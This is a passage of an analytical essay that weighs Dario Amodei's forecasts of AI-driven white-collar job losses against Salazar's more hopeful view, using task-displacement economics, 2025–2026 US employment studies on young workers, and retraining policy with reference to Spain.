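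Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and critics accused him of hype. But he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn when people use their models, which he admitted was against his own economic interest.

Amodei's wording has changed several times since. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him writing in January 2026 that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over the same one to five years. This is a weaker claim than his original warning, because a disrupted job may survive. In May he suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people may do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. By June he was gloomier again, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite all efforts to prevent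 it, but he no longer gave a percentage. Anthropic also gave no figure in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), which accepts that some displacement may be unavoidable but adds that "we cannot say how much". In September the company outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, took from these the headline figure of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years.

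### Where he and Salazar disagree

Salazar wrote that AI systems do not have to replace people's tasks in full, and Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of one group of jobs. Taken literally, both statements can be true, but Salazar and Amodei disagree about what is likely.

Salazar and Amodei are closer on the speed of AI than their reputations suggest. Salazar wrote in 2018 that AI was moving too fast for any generation to grow up with it, and in 2023 she called its progress exponential. Unlike her, Amodei concludes that the pace may overwhelm the mechanisms that restored employment after earlier inventions. One is the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people want so much more of it that the total work involved grows. Another is comparative advantage, which gives people work in whatever they do least badly compared with machines, even if the machines are better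 at everything.

Salazar and Amodei disagree about the scale of job losses, which is a factual question, but only Amodei has given numbers that anyone can check. They also differ on who will lose work. Salazar expected losses in mechanical jobs and low-impact decisions, and wanted people to keep sharing the important decisions in fields such as law. Amodei included law among the professions at risk. A law firm could keep people involved in important decisions, as she wanted, and still cut jobs, as he forecast, because one experienced lawyer with good software can take responsibility for a case without junior staff.

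Salazar's and Amodei's remedies differ mostly in emphasis. Both want the public to understand what is coming, favour AI that works alongside people, and think people can influence the outcome. Amodei compared AI to a train that people cannot stop but can steer ten degrees off its course. He goes much further than Salazar on money. His June proposals include training grants, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support for a large part of the workforce. They differ on money because they disagree about how many jobs will disappear. Education may be enough if a few mechanical jobs go, but it would not replace the income of a fifth of the workforce.

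### From changed tasks to surviving jobs

Salazar's hope depends on people keeping their jobs and carrying on with the rest of their work when AI takes over some of their tasks. Suppose ten people in an office process 1,000 insurance claims a week, and AI cuts the hours each claim needs by 40%. Six people can then process the same 1,000 claims, so four of the ten jobs are no longer necessary, even though AI has not taken over anyone's whole job.

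To keep all ten people busy, the office would have to process about 1,667 claims, or 67% more. If AI saves a share $s$ of the hours, the growth in output that keeps everyone employed is

$$\frac{1}{1-s} - 1$$

If AI cuts the labour needed per unit of output by 10%, output has to grow by only 11% to keep the same number of jobs. With the 90% cut in Amodei's more hopeful version, jobs are protected only if customers want ten times as much output as before.

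Whether customers want more depends on the product. If labour is the office's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by 40%. Customers could then have 67% more claims handled for the same total, so all ten jobs survive only if customers spend at least as much as before. That is unlikely for insurance claims, because their number depends on how many pipes burst and cars crash. It is more plausible for software or translation, which many people would buy more of if the price fell.

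Salazar's reply is that extra output can mean better work as well as more of it. The Associated Press, for example, used the time it saved on earnings reports for deeper stories. The ten workers could also share the remaining hours and work 24 a week instead of 40. Both outcomes are possible, but someone has to pay for the deeper stories, and the shorter week leaves the workers poorer unless the owner gives up the saving.

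The office may also shrink without dismissing anyone. If one person leaves each year, it can hire nobody for four years. The remaining staff would all experience AI as a complement to their work, as Salazar recommends, and the loss would fall on the four people who would otherwise have been hired.

### New tasks and the historical precedent

The office example leaves out new kinds of work, which are central to Salazar's comparison with earlier industrial revolutions. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers a way of measuring them. It treats production as a range of tasks that either people or machines perform. When machines take over tasks, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). When new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, demand rises (the reinstatement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, and the resulting growth raises demand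 for people in the tasks that machines have not taken (the productivity effect).

They measure demand for labour by the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers:

$$\text{wage bill} = \text{value added} \times \text{labour share}$$

In the simplest version of their model, the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. If people do seven tasks in ten and machines take over one of the seven, the labour share falls from 70% to 60%. Value added must then grow by about 17% to keep total pay the same. If a new task for people replaces one of the machines' old tasks, the share returns to 70%.

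This is why they worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", which replace workers but barely improve productivity. They give automated customer service as an example. Salazar warned that fear of AI would delay its benefits, but a company can replace call-centre staff with a system that benefits hardly anyone.

Her argument has some historical support. Between 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn machines replaced manual work on American farms, labour's share of agricultural income fell from 33% to 17%. Over the following decades activity moved into industry, where labour's share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890, and total demand for labour grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the same forces for the US private sector after the Second World War and found that the balance between them changed around the late 1980s.

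| Change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wage bill per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly made up for lost ones. In the second, they made up for only half, and the shortfall reduced demand for labour by about 10% over the three decades. Manufacturing did much worse, with displacement of about 1.1% a year.

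Acemoglu and Restrepo infer these effects from changes in labour's share of an industry's income. They count any fall that wages and the cost of capital can't explain as displacement, and any unexplained rise as reinstatement. If an industry automates and creates new tasks within the same five years, this method measures only the difference, so both effects may be larger than the table suggests. They also assume competitive markets, so if pay fell because a few large employers had become more powerful, the fall would look like automation in their figures.

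Salazar could fairly answer that new tasks kept appearing throughout. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. Total pay per head also grew, though slowly. So the precedent supports her prediction that new tasks will appear, but not the assumption that enough will. The data stop in 2017, before generative AI, and cannot show which period the 2020s will resemble.

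### Employment in 2025 and 2026

Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But the mass unemployment he described had not begun by the summer of 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, compared workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among the more exposed workers and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's explanation, which is close to Salazar's view, is that the US government's list contains no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes.

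However, McCrory's comparison of unemployment by occupation can miss graduates who haven't found a first job, because they have no previous occupation. He himself noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened.

The most detailed evidence on those workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The three Stanford economists used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment in each group by age.

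Overall they found no widespread loss of jobs. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths was 19% below that in the other three, compared with 15% below in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

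Firms had not dismissed young people in exposed jobs at a higher rate. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell in both the most and least exposed work, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed. The gap came from hiring. This resembles the office that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, and it was an early step in the sequence Amodei feared. But hiring may not explain the whole effect, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

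Another of their results fits Salazar's case for AI that complements people. They used a classification of people's conversations with Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps the worker. The declines in employment among young people were concentrated in the first group. In the second, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This does not show that an employer could have saved the jobs by using AI differently, because some tasks may be easier to hand over completely.

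AI may not have caused the whole gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but exposed jobs also tend to employ more graduates. Once the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, and the statistical evidence for it became much weaker. Education might be a separate explanation, or it might be the reason AI affects these jobs, since the models are good at what people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remained when the economists left out technology firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young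 Workers*, write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is causing these changes.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar effects among new graduates. For those most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the lost pay came from moving into lower-paying sectors. Earnings can fall this way even if base pay within each job holds steady, as it did in the Stanford data. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that computer science graduates were among the worst affected and compares their prospects with graduating into a major recession. Learning to program has not protected them, although Spaniards in Deloitte's 2024 survey had ranked it first among the skills that AI would make more important.

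The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs overall than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Again the main cause was reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers named AI as a possible reason.

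The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on how the researchers extend the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, got twice that by assuming that white-collar industries would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. If the assumed growth were 1.4%, his gap would shrink to less than two million. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), he also found that these industries produced more while employing fewer people. Their employment had fallen 1.9% from its peak, so output had not grown enough to keep everyone in work. But the peak came in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, which was too early for companies to have reorganised around it, so something else must have started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

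All of these figures are American, and Spain's may differ. Arntz and colleagues found that Spaniards did more automatable tasks than Americans in the same occupations. Spain has also long had one of the highest unemployment rates in the European Union, and Acemoglu and Restrepo expect automation to bring smaller gains where labour is plentiful and wages are low. Figures on collective dismissals would be a poor guide to what is happening there. Under Spain's Workers' Statute, dismissals at a firm with fewer than 100 employees normally count as collective only if they affect at least ten people within 90 days. The claims office could dismiss four people at once without appearing in those figures, and a firm that just stops recruiting would not appear either. The number of young people whom Spanish firms hire into exposed occupations would be a better measure.

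### Training people whom nobody hires

Salazar's main remedy is education, and a very large number of people could need it. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey projection by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to change jobs over the next decade. Like Salazar, they think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. However, only about one in seven of these workers could move with little or no retraining, and almost half have no clear route to a new job. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Learning to think strategically about AI would not qualify an office clerk to work as a nurse. She would need a licence, years of study and an income in the meantime.

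These numbers are estimates of how hard the moves would be. They don't measure how people fare after a course, so they aren't evidence that retraining works. The "gentle stroll" of the robots book depends on retraining working for millions of people.

Young people who have never had a job face another difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge found in books and written procedures. Employment had grown among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice and from mentors. A university can teach the first kind of knowledge, but people acquire most of the second at work. If firms hire fewer beginners, a graduate may take many courses and still lack what employers want. More training may also only change which applicant gets the one available job.

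Training can still help young people move towards work that is less exposed to AI, where employment in their age group has grown. So far that growth has not quite made up for the losses in more exposed work, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by about 2% while it rose for every older group.

Amodei's measures have a similar gap. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone with no previous wage, and a tax incentive for keeping existing staff does not create jobs for newcomers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists expanded unemployment insurance as the first priority in a scenario with 10% unemployment, but such insurance usually requires a work record. Paid traineeships would help newcomers more directly because they combine a course with practice. OdiseIA could ask employers at its 2027 summit to offer some.
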